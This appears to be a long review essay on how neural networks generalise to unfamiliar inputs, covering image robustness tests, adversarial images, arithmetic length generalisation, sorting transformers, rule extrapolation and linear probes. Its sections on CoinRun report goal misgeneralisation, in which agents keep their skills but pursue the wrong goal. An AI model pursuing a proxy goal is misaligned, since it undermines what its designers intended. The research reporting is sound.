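The test sets differ in difficulty and in their number of categories, so results are best compared across each row. When the researchers removed only the images similar to the sketches, accuracy on the sketches was 44.78%, about 30 percentage points above the estimate for a network trained on ImageNet. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

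However, many other sketches remained in the data. If CLIP was trained on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, it might have combined what it learned from them to recognise a sketch of a dog. That would be real generalisation, but easier than recognising a sketch after training on none. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not try to remove every sketch, partly because it is unclear what counts as one, as with a photograph of a tattooed arm.

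ImageNet-C, a standard test since 2019, adds noise, blur and similar defects to photographs. It has become less useful because the web, a common source of training data, is full of blurred and badly compressed pictures. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six distortions that they expected to be very rare online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. The researchers tested 58 vision models on pictures from 16 broad categories, and 19 people in a laboratory classified some of the same kinds of picture.

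One large model was right about 99.8% of the undistorted photographs. Its score fell to 88.2% when the researchers changed the brightness in a chequerboard pattern, to 45.2% on the mosaics and to 24.6% on the pictures with stickers. After further training on distorted pictures, it scored 80.6% on the mosaics and 67.4% on the pictures with stickers, so the distorted pictures still contained much of the information it needed.

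People also found the distorted pictures difficult. The best models were far more accurate than the best person on three of the distortions, including the stickers, and about equally accurate on the other three. But people were more accurate than every model on the most severe version of the vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had done much better than the best models on distorted images in general.

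Web-scale training therefore exposed models to the kinds of images used in some of the old tests, most clearly those with blur and noise, but it also made models better at recognising objects in unfamiliar pictures. The 2025 results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. One weakness of the study is that it partly used the models' low scores as evidence that the distortions were unfamiliar. A model that generalised perfectly would score well even on unfamiliar distortions, so this method would wrongly class them as familiar. But in a separate comparison of image features, the new pictures also differed more from the web data than those in ImageNet-C did.

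Accurate models may still sort pictures differently from people. Li and colleagues measured whether models and people made mistakes on the same pictures, using

κ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pictures. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Between models and people, κ ranged from 0 to 0.4. The researchers think the models probably used the background, among other things. A model that recognises a boat from the water visible between the stickers might not recognise a boat in a garage.

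Armstrong (2026) makes a similar point about wolves and huskies in the post *Value generalisation Theory of Change*. A modern image model could probably tell them apart because it has seen so many of both, but he says this only brings the test inside the training distribution. He is right that the test would then no longer measure how the model generalises beyond its training data. For someone who only needs to identify wolves, though, more data may be a good solution.

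### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered to make a network misclassify it. In one example, changes too small for people to see made a network label a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The altered pictures often fooled other networks too, and even produced the same wrong labels. This was evidence against researchers' initial view that each attack exploited accidents of a particular network's training.

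*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) discusses a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which suggests that image features people can't detect carry some information about the categories. The researchers trained networks only on adversarial images, giving each image the wrong label that the attack was meant to produce. The networks still classified ordinary photographs well. When the researchers instead removed the features people can't detect from the training data, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

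The features that networks use could be artefacts or real properties of the objects themselves. Buckner compares them with lens flare, the streaks and spots that a bright light can leave on a photograph. A viewer can tell from a flare where the light was, but the flare exists only because of the camera's lens, so it is an artefact. Many birds, on the other hand, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that people can't, and those contrasts are real features of the feathers.

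Buckner connects this with Goodman's riddle. W. V. Quine had suggested that "green" seems a natural predicate to us because evolution shaped our sense of similarity to track properties that helped our ancestors survive. As Buckner points out, Quine's account gives people some reason to trust their own predicates but doesn't rule out other projectible predicates. Networks may have found some of these, and Buckner speculates that such features may help explain why networks predict the shapes of proteins so well.

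Buckner proposes several ways to detect artefacts. Researchers could find out which design choices produce which features, as engineers did when they traced chequerboard patterns in generated images to one step in the network's processing. They could also check whether very different methods find the same feature. A third test is to intervene on the feature and see whether anything else about the object changes. For example, Buckner used to get a visual migraine whenever he cycled through a certain forest on a sunny day. The migraine was a perfect sign that he was in the forest, but curing it would not have changed anything about the forest itself.

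The second test needs care, because networks that differ in many ways can still share parts of their design. Edamadaka and colleagues' models represented unfamiliar molecules similarly because of such shared design, and nearly all of them performed poorly. Whether something counts as an artefact can also depend on a person's purpose. For example, the director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares because he liked what they suggested about the future.

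Buckner says that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial image shows. This is plausible for the meaningless patterns that some attackers generate from scratch, which networks label with great confidence. In 2019 Zhou and Firestone found that people could guess the networks' labels for many such patterns at rates well above chance, so the networks may be responding to what a pattern looks like. Buckner's claim is much less plausible for the panda, because the picture is still a photograph of a panda after an attacker makes changes too slight for people to notice. Even if the feature behind the answer "gibbon" is real and normally goes with gibbons, here it appears in a picture of a panda, so the network's answer is wrong.

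### An agent that ran past the coin

Shortcuts can also affect what a system tries to achieve. In reinforcement learning, a network chooses an agent's actions, and training adjusts the network so that the agent earns more reward. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts on the left of each level and earns a reward only if it gets past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

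The agents could have learned to move right or to go to the wall. To find out which, the researchers tested an agent on levels where it could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, which fitted "move right". The system's critic, a second component that estimates how much reward is coming, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and they hardly changed when a coin was visible. Training on the same levels had therefore given two parts of one system different shortcuts.

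In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it was then offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. This is an error only if the engineers wanted it to find lines rather than yellow things, and its training was consistent with either goal. The coin experiment did have a stated objective, although the training levels did not distinguish reaching the coin from moving right.

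A model can learn a shortcut that matches the intended goal only imperfectly in training. In one game, an agent earned rewards only by opening chests with keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were now useless.

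More varied training often helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, however, agents kept relying on its usual location until Langosco and colleagues spread it over quite a large area. A few extra examples can therefore be very effective, but engineers can supply them only if they know which features to separate.

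### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Armstrong wants AI systems to find these ambiguities for themselves. He defines a model as a set of features and a probability distribution over their values. A simple model of a gas might relate pressure, temperature and volume by the ideal gas law, while a more detailed model might describe individual atoms. He uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the features or concepts in one model of the world break down in another. Concept extrapolation is the task of carrying a concept over to the new model.

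A physicist can translate the detailed model back into pressure, temperature and volume and check whether it gives the same probabilities as the simple one. If it does, the detailed model only refines the simple one. If the gas contains several kinds of atom, the old law may no longer be accurate, in which case the physicist has also found an error in the simple model. One commenter asks how splintering differs from underspecification, in which many different predictors can fit the same training data. One difference is that underspecification exists before anything changes, while splintering happens when the learner's model of the world changes. But Armstrong's definition of splintering also covers changes as small as a new colour of car, so the two ideas will often describe the same failure.

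In an early test, Armstrong and his colleagues used pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face had the word "happy" and every other face had "sad". In a set of unlabelled pictures, the words did not always match the expressions. The task was to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, so that a person could choose between them.

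The unlabelled images largely determine which features are useful. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of images that show either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two obvious features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a single curve of one digit would also be enough to sort the images. If the learner then sees many unlabelled images that pair a zero with a one, the top and bottom digits become the useful features, whereas seeing digits whose left and right halves don't match would make other features useful.

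For this reason, another commenter thinks the faces test is really about clustering. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups by expression and word. Two groups would match the labelled pictures, and the program could label the other two "happy" and "sad" in either order, which gives the two classifiers. This seems a fair objection to calling the task out-of-distribution, since the learner already has examples of the new kinds of picture. However, those examples have no labels, and the original examples don't settle which labels are right.

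*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on the coin game using ACE, an algorithm developed by Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. An agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then recorded images while exploring 50 levels with randomly placed coins, but received no information about rewards. From these images, ACE produced two candidate goals, corresponding to moving right and getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two. In the full version, a person looked at one picture for each goal and chose the correct goal. The agent then trained on the new levels using its own estimate of the reward for that goal.

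| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% |

The simplest agent scored over 50% because it often ran into the coin by chance. The standard agent did only slightly better, and the researchers saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. In the same situation, the ACE agent went back for the coin. It still failed in more than a quarter of the levels, though the success rates don't show how often it died on the way to the coin.

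Armstrong and colleagues concluded that goal misgeneralisation is solvable. Their result shows that a system can turn an unnoticed ambiguity into a question that a person can answer, which is useful. But the agent had already explored the new levels and trained on them, so the experiment did not test it in an unseen kind of environment. The person's choice also supplied information that the original rewards lacked. One choice was enough because there were only two candidates, but narrowing a thousand equally likely candidates down to one would take about ten yes-or-no answers. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it finds the candidates, so it is hard to judge whether it would work with features less obvious than a coin. Fortune (2023) reported that a patent was pending and that investors had valued the company at $24 million.

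### Extending values

In a series of posts in 2026, Armstrong proposed a research programme on "value generalisation", the extension of human values to situations nobody has encountered. An AI system would first recognise that a situation is new in a way that matters to people's values. It would then work out which concepts are relevant and extend them, asking a person when it is unsure.

Armstrong thinks that extending values is harder than extending scientific concepts. Scientists could refine the concept of heat and discard vitalism, the idea of a special life force, because they needed concepts only to explain and predict things. A system with the goal of preventing suffering can't drop "suffering" just because its latest model of the world makes better predictions without it. Observations alone also can't determine how the concept should apply to new cases, such as a new kind of mind.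 He warns that research on value generalisation would probably make AI systems more capable in other ways too, and he wants to do this research early, while the systems are weaker.

If observation can't settle how to extend a value, it is unclear what would count as success. Armstrong's standard is that a system should extend the value at least as well as any human would. But people disagree, and his argument about extending concepts in steps suggests this may be partly because they met the cases in a different order. For some cases, several extensions may be equally good by this standard.

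Armstrong also argues that language models lack people's general ability to deal with new situations. To illustrate this, he gave Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of the story about Diogenes, in which someone grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and argues that the fellow is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. The model answered that the fellow was human. It mentioned Plato and the plucked chicken, but did not raise the possibility that the fellow might be one. This is weak evidence, because most people would also assume that the "fellow" was a person. Armstrong admits that the prompt was misleading, but says that a system should be able to question a misleading description.

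A commenter replies that people who saw Diogenes' chicken had far more information than a few words can give. Armstrong accepts that a system trained to describe scenes could solve this case. But he expects other failures after each improvement, and he cites self-driving cars, which he thinks still need human oversight because they can't deal consistently with novel situations. He concedes that people who expect steady improvement to be enough can also cite the record of self-driving cars.

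Other commenters doubt that a separate programme is necessary. One argues that language models learn their values from human writing, so those values should extend about as far as people's own do, and the models should hesitate where people would. Another, responding to the CoinRun result, says that any AI capable of scientific research would notice that "get the coin" and "go right" both fit its experience, and would then run an experiment or ask someone. An experiment would not have helped in CoinRun, because the new levels gave no information about rewards, so the agent would have had to ask.

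## Rules whose correct extension can be checked

Any two whole numbers have exactly one sum, however long they are, and an ordinary computer can find it. It is similarly easy to check whether a string belongs to a formal language, which is a set of strings that obey exact rules. By contrast, people may never agree on how to extend a value such as the prevention of suffering to a new kind of mind. If a model gives a wrong answer in arithmetic or formal languages, ambiguity in the concept can't explain the error. It is still hard to tell from the error what rule the model learned.

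### Kripke's argument applied to language models

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) uses Kripke's argument to criticise the usual tests of language models. A language model learns an expression from the contexts in which people have used it, so its training data are like a speaker's past sums. Those data fit both addition and many functions like quus. Testing the model on more sums, even unusual ones, only adds a finite number of cases, so a high score can't establish which function the model will follow next.

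They consider several replies to the sceptic. Training gives a model probabilities for contexts it has never met, much as a disposition covers questions nobody has asked, but the sceptic can ask why the new contexts should follow the old pattern. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure, so someone could program addition into one, but training might still not produce it. Another reply comes from learning theory, where a learner can assume that every number in an endless list is positive until it meets a negative one, and so revises that assumption at most once. Barman and colleagues object that this strategy presupposes that the learner's terms keep the same meaning as the list grows, which is what the sceptic doubts. Kripke's own solution relies on correction by other speakers, whereas a test only compares a model's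 answers with a fixed record of earlier judgements.

The argument supports their conclusion about tests, but not their further conclusion that we shouldn't expect models to learn rules from finite use. Children also see only finitely many sums, and Kripke's sceptic accepts that they will go on to answer 125. Whether a network does the same depends on its inductive bias, and experiments are needed to find out.

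### Addition beyond the trained length

Barman and colleagues further trained several pretrained language models on 50,000 addition problems with numbers up to a fixed length, then tested them on longer numbers. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model and longest trained numbers | Method | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
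|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | Ordinary text | 30.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Digit columns | 99.50 | 58.34 | 1.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Ordinary text | 94.44 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| | Added number features | 97.69 | 26.65 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Ordinary text | 76.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Added number features | 98.50 | 73.40 | 10.35 |
| | Column labels | 91.80 | 72.85 | 34.20 |
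| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Ordinary text | 98.60 | 13.60 | 2.29 |
| | Added number features | 99.11 | 33.55 | 8.18 |

The "digit columns" method replaces the written numbers with vectors and gives the model a separate decoder with information about which digits line up. "Added number features" adds numerical information to the ordinary text and trains the model to represent things like carries. "Column labels" only marks each digit with its column and includes no procedure for carrying, yet it raised Qwen's score on the longest numbers from 0 to 34.20%.

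The researchers tried other remedies on the simpler task of deciding whether every number in a sequence is positive. They told Llama-3.1-70B to answer "true" until it met a negative number and "false" from then on. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They also trained small networks from scratch on sequences of up to 40 numbers. Networks that learned to write down the running answer after each number stayed accurate on longer sequences than those trained only on the final answer, but they too failed once the sequences were long enough. The researchers also tried a different formula for the network's attention, the mechanism that lets each position draw selectively on earlier ones.

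Barman and colleagues say that each remedy adds structure that finite use doesn't supply. This is a reasonable description of the column labels, but it makes their position hard to test, because they can attribute any success to the added structure and any failure to the lack of a rule.

### A wrong rule or a slip?

Linguists distinguish competence, knowing a rule, from performance, applying it with limited memory and attention. A person who knows how to add will still make mistakes with 40-digit numbers. Similarly, a model's wrong answers could come from having learned the wrong rule or from mistakes in applying the right one.

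Comparing accuracy at different lengths can show whether a model has learned addition but makes random slips, with the same small chance of error in every column. Llama-3.2-1B was right on 94.44% of sums of trained lengths. Even if those sums averaged only eight digits, a model with that accuracy that made only random slips would get about 99.3% of columns right, and so about 89% of sums one or two digits longer than the longest it had trained on. Llama-3.2-1B got 0.10% of those longer sums right, so random slips can't explain the drop.

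The drop doesn't show that the model learned a definite wrong rule, though. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, studied a much simpler case posed by the psychologist Gary Marcus in 1998. A network learns to copy five-digit binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, which end in 0. People who learn the task this way usually copy odd numbers without difficulty. An ordinary network copied all the training numbers correctly but only 12% of the odd ones. The last input was never active in training, so gradient descent never changed the weights attached to it. The network had learned to copy the first four digits but not what to do with a 1 in the fifth position. A network that used the same weights at every position got 100%.

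Something similar may happen when a language model trained on fifteen digits is given a sixteenth. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test two abilities at once, representing the number and adding it. Their extra training made the last digit of the sum readable from Llama-3.2-1B's internal activations with 84.8% accuracy, up from 12.7%. But they measured this on numbers below 1,000, so the result can't show which ability failed on the long ones.

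Another source of evidence is the type of mistake. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leading digit first, so it has to anticipate carries from columns it hasn't written yet. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity,

Φ = (sum of the next column) / 10 + (sum of the column after that) / 100 + ...,

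and rounds down to get the carry. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so for the hundreds column Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, which is right because the total is 651.

If the estimate is slightly noisy, errors should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. The model's errors followed this pattern, and the best fit gave the noise a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, the model would get the carry wrong about 34% of the time when Φ is 1.02, 2% when it is 1.10, and almost never when it is 1.51. Pushing the model's activations in the direction associated with a larger or smaller carry changed the digit it wrote, and a smaller push was enough when the activations were already near a boundary.

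When the model made a mistake, its activations still contained much of the information needed for the right answer. The model wrote 86.26% of digits correctly. When Wen and colleagues used a probe to read the column sum from the activations and combined it with the true carry, they got 96.0% of digits right. Combining the true column sum with the carry read from the activations gave only 90.5%, so the probes read the carry less reliably than the column sum. Without any true values, the best version using probes reached 89.56%.

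Without noise, the method would always give the correct carry, so this looks like the right rule executed badly. But the method needs more precision as numbers get longer. For 999 + 1, Φ in the thousands column is 1.000, and for 998 + 1 it is 0.999. Each extra digit can make this difference ten times smaller. The method taught in school works from right to left and needs only the sum of one column and a carry at each step. So a model can compute the right function in the ideal case and still use a method that no finite machine could extend to very long numbers.

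### Models that are given the rule

Barman and colleagues argue that two abilities let a learner generalise beyond its examples. Abstraction replaces particular values with variables, and recursion applies a procedure repeatedly to its own results. They tested abstraction with 214 pairs of word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Her income is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, or in general (a − b − c) × d. In the second problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each, which gives $3,485. A model had to write the general expression for the first problem, then apply its own expression to the numbers in the second.

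Ten models took the test. When they solved the new problems directly, Qwen3-32B scored 91.6% and Qwen3-8B 90.2%. Using their own expressions, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%, so the two models differed much more than their direct scores showed. The researchers then increased the numbers so the largest in each problem had 13 digits. The Qwen models' scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3% to 2.3%. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model got nothing right, although it still wrote about 78% of the expressions correctly.

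These failures were mostly in calculation rather than abstraction. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct expression for 191 problems, then got 181 of them right with the original numbers but only 90 with the large ones. Its accuracy with the large numbers was similar, at 45.3%, when it received them already matched to their variables and solved the problem directly. The models had no calculator, the researchers had switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning, and answers were limited to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

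An easier test compared numerical answers with formulas on 190 addition and subtraction problems. Qwen3-8B gave the right number 90.0% of the time and the right formula 64.7% of the time. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, which rejected formulas that were equivalent to the expected one but written differently. After seeing five worked examples, several smaller models did at least as well on formulas as on numbers.

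To test recursion, the researchers gave five models a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit from the right, and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit ones, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to 0%. Random slips alone would have lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy to about 48%, which is fairly close to the 39% observed.

Qwen3-32B's written steps show that it must have found most of its correct answers without following the procedure. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of those steps. It removed the last digits correctly in over 99.9% of steps, but it got the new carry right in only 49.4%, about as often as if it had always written the same carry, and the output digit right in 14.2%. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a row of zeros as its working, which would have led to 100,000, and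 then gave the correct answer, 96,460. If it was making occasional slips, they were in whatever other method it used.

A model can also answer correctly despite poor reasoning when guessing is easy. On 500 yes-or-no geometry questions, each with the rule stated in the prompt, OLMo answered 57.4% correctly but gave a sound derivation for only 17.6%.

### Algorithms inside the network

If researchers can find the procedure a network uses, they can check directly whether it works on longer inputs. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, did this with small transformers that sort lists of numbers. Each network had two attention layers, though one is enough for the task. In one experiment, they trained the networks on lists of 16 different numbers between 1 and 128. All the networks sorted such lists almost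 perfectly.

When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly and the others failed almost completely. The networks had therefore learned at least two different algorithms. Only the networks that used both layers could also sort much longer lists. The training data were the same, so the random starting weights determined which algorithm each network learned. When these weights were equally large in both layers, 26% of networks learned the two-layer algorithm. Making the second layer's starting weights 30% larger raised this to 100%, and making the first layer's 20% larger reduced it to 0%.

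The one-layer algorithm fails on consecutive numbers such as 40, 41, 42, even in a list of the trained length. Lists like that are very rare in training, because 16 numbers chosen at random from 128 are about 7.6 apart on average. The average gap falls to about 2 with 64 numbers, and with all 128 every gap is 1. The networks' accuracy fell on longer lists because those lists contain more consecutive numbers, which the algorithm had never handled correctly. The learned rule was clearly wrong, but ordinary tests on short lists would probably not have revealed it.

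It would be natural to conclude that using more of the network helps, but finding the smallest number in a list gave the opposite result. There the two-layer networks did worse on long lists, because they had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum. The one-layer networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest a reason. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to a score, so to favour the minimum over n copies of the next number a network needs

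e^(score of minimum) > n × e^(score of next number),

which means that the scores must differ by more than ln n. That is 2.3 for ten copies and 4.6 for a hundred. The preference for simple functions that Mingard and colleagues measured is therefore not enough to predict how a network will extend a rule. One also has to know which inputs its algorithm gets wrong and whether the new setting makes them common.

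*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives a related theoretical result. Examples below a certain task-dependent length can't distinguish some competing behaviours. Around that length, informative cases become much more common as examples get longer, so a few long examples can be more useful than many short ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) discusses a stronger guarantee, a computable length N such that training on strings up to length N is enough to get every longer string right. Such a guarantee has to exclude some rules in advance, because a version of quus that starts to differ from addition just after N would fit all the examples.

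*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) gives conditions under which a model built from several others can perform their combined task on longer inputs. Each component must already be able to do its own part at that length.

The evidence about algorithms in large language models is less clear. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B has a general mechanism for decimal addition that it uses for sums in many forms. This gives some reason to trust it on new sums, as long as the mechanism still determines the output. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues, however, that nobody has found an addition mechanism that passes a basic test. If researchers change a digit inside the network, the answer should change correctly, including the carry. For example,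 changing 47 to 44 in 47 + 35 should turn 82 into 79, with both digits changing because there is no longer a carry. Most studies haven't used sums with carries, so the mechanisms they found might be only part of what the model does.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small network on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer, and the network learned to carry by storing the incoming carry in that space. Large models may lack such a mechanism because their training text never forced them to carry systematically. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) thinks that networks often capture real regularities, but as fragments that work locally rather than as a few general principles. This would fit a model that handles familiar sums in several overlapping ways and has no single procedure to extend to unfamiliar ones.

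### Prompts that break a rule

In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) tested what models do when a prompt has already broken one rule, whereas in tests on longer inputs every rule still holds. In one of their formal languages, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, with all the a's first, as in "aaabbb". The prompt "bbaab" breaks the order rule, and nothing added later can repair that, but a model can still make the numbers equal by adding one more "a".

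The study covers five types of network trained on six languages. The table compares how often, in per cent, transformers and LSTMs kept the unbroken rule. LSTMs are an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory.

| Language | Rule still possible to keep | Chance | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0 | 86.2 | 44.5 |
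| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0 | 100.0 | 6.7 |
| a's, then as many b's | Equal numbers | 15.4 | 37.6 | 65.7 |
| Two kinds of bracket, properly nested | One kind nested and paired | 12.7 | 54.3 | 98.0 |
| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | Equal numbers | 0.3 | 6.8 | 18.7 |
| Two kinds of bracket, paired | One kind paired | 12.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

The transformer did best on three languages and the LSTM on the other three, though they were nearly equal on the last. In the first two languages the transformer also failed on ordinary prompts, so it had not learned the rule. The scores are somewhat generous because the researchers reported each network's highest accuracy during training and counted only completions the network finished.

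It is easy to check whether a completion has equal numbers of a's and b's, but harder to say whether it should. The training distribution gives the prompt "bbaab" a probability of zero. The probability of the next symbol is the probability of the longer string divided by that of the prompt, which here is 0/0 and therefore undefined. Mészáros and colleagues propose that an ideal learner would consider every program that could have produced the training data, give shorter programs more weight, and continue the prompt as those programs would. No computer could do this exactly, and the result depends on the programming language, as Kolmogorov complexity does.

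The paper also acknowledges that one language can have several equivalent sets of rules. The language of strings like "aaabbb" could have a single rule, that the first half is all a's and the second half all b's. The prompt "bbaab" breaks that rule, leaving no other rule to keep. Keeping the numbers of a's and b's equal seems natural, but the training strings alone don't make it correct.

### Long written computations and formal proofs

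A forward pass is one run of a network, from the text so far to the next token. It goes through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence, however long the problem is. A model that outputs intermediate results can build on them in later passes.

In one experiment, Barman and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B rules made of one to five simple operations, such as doubling or subtracting. The model got 99.6% of the single operations right. When given the numbered steps of a rule, it scored 27.5% if it could write only the final answer and 97.2% if it also wrote the intermediate results. It could do the individual operations and had the whole procedure in both conditions, so the low score reflects how little it could compute before answering.

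*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) finds that written reasoning extends to longer problems only to a limited degree if the model writes with a finite alphabet, whereas an infinite alphabet would allow any computation. The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* compares a model's working with the working that teachers ask children to show. A child who uses the right method has probably learned multiplication, even if the answer contains a slip, but a model's working is simply more output and might not reflect how it reached the answer. Qwen3-32B's row of zeros shows that this can happen.

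A formal proof avoids that concern because a program checks every step, however the model found it. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (May 2026), describes a DeepMind system that settled nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that in August, Astra solved the ten problems using about $2,000 worth of tokens and then formalised each argument in Lean.

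OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that a single model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and produced 722 manuscripts. The model used an average of three hours of computing per solution. OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs. The company was prepared to spend far more on the most famous problems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* puts the cost of OpenAI's work on the Millennium Prize Problems at millions of dollars.

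Systems built on language models can therefore apply exact rules over long stretches of new material. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models could not have copied the solutions from their training text. The collapses that Barman and colleagues found are no evidence against this, because they tested much weaker models, often with little room to write. They also accept that tools might extend the range. With a calculator, for instance, a model working with 13-digit numbers would only have to choose the operation and copy the digits correctly.

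The proofs show much less about what the system can do in a single forward pass. A system that can prove a theorem in three hours might still be unable to add two very long numbers in one pass, just as a mathematician might need paper to add them. Writing out the steps can also turn one long, unfamiliar problem into many short, familiar ones. Because the system can discard failed attempts before anyone sees them, a correct proof is poor evidence of how often the system makes mistakes.

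Still, every written step comes from a forward pass, and much of the text those passes respond to is new. If a proof took 10,000 passes and each had a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole chain would succeed only about 37% of the time without corrections. So either the individual passes are extremely reliable or the system is good at finding and fixing its mistakes, and we can't tell which from the finished proof alone.

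## Concept directions inside a network on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers cannot tell from a network's answer to an unfamiliar input whether the network still represents the concept it learned, so they examine its activations, the numbers its units output as it processes an input. In a language model, each layer typically produces a few thousand of these numbers for every token, and researchers treat them as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions.

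### Directions and probes

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as directions in this space. The activations y for an input would then be a sum,

y = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + ...,

where each w is the direction for one concept and each z is how strongly that concept is present. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that even if this is true, a linear method may not be able to read the concepts back. If a network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions overlap. With a million concepts, 100 of them present at once, about 920 dimensions would be enough for a non-linear method to recover the concepts, but a linear method would need about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096. These figures are rough, because the formulas behind them leave out constant factors.

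A linear probe reads a concept from its position along one direction. To fit a probe for truth, researchers run labelled statements through a model, record the activations at the last token, and look for a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones. The simplest method is to take the difference of means, which Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, write as

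θ = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the average of the activations for true statements and μ₋ the average for false ones. A new statement's score is θ · x, which means multiplying each coordinate of θ by the matching coordinate of x and adding the results.

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 if the statement's city and country belong together and −2 if they don't. If all the training statements are affirmative, the true ones are at (1, 2) and the false ones at (−1, −2), so θ is (2, 4).

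| Statement | Activations | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 10 | True |
| Paris is in Australia | (−1, −2) | −10 | False |
| Paris is not in Australia | (1, −2) | −6 | False |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 6 | True |

The probe gets every negated statement wrong, although the first coordinate still tracks truth perfectly. The probe has learned a shortcut, like the classifier that sorted dogs by background.

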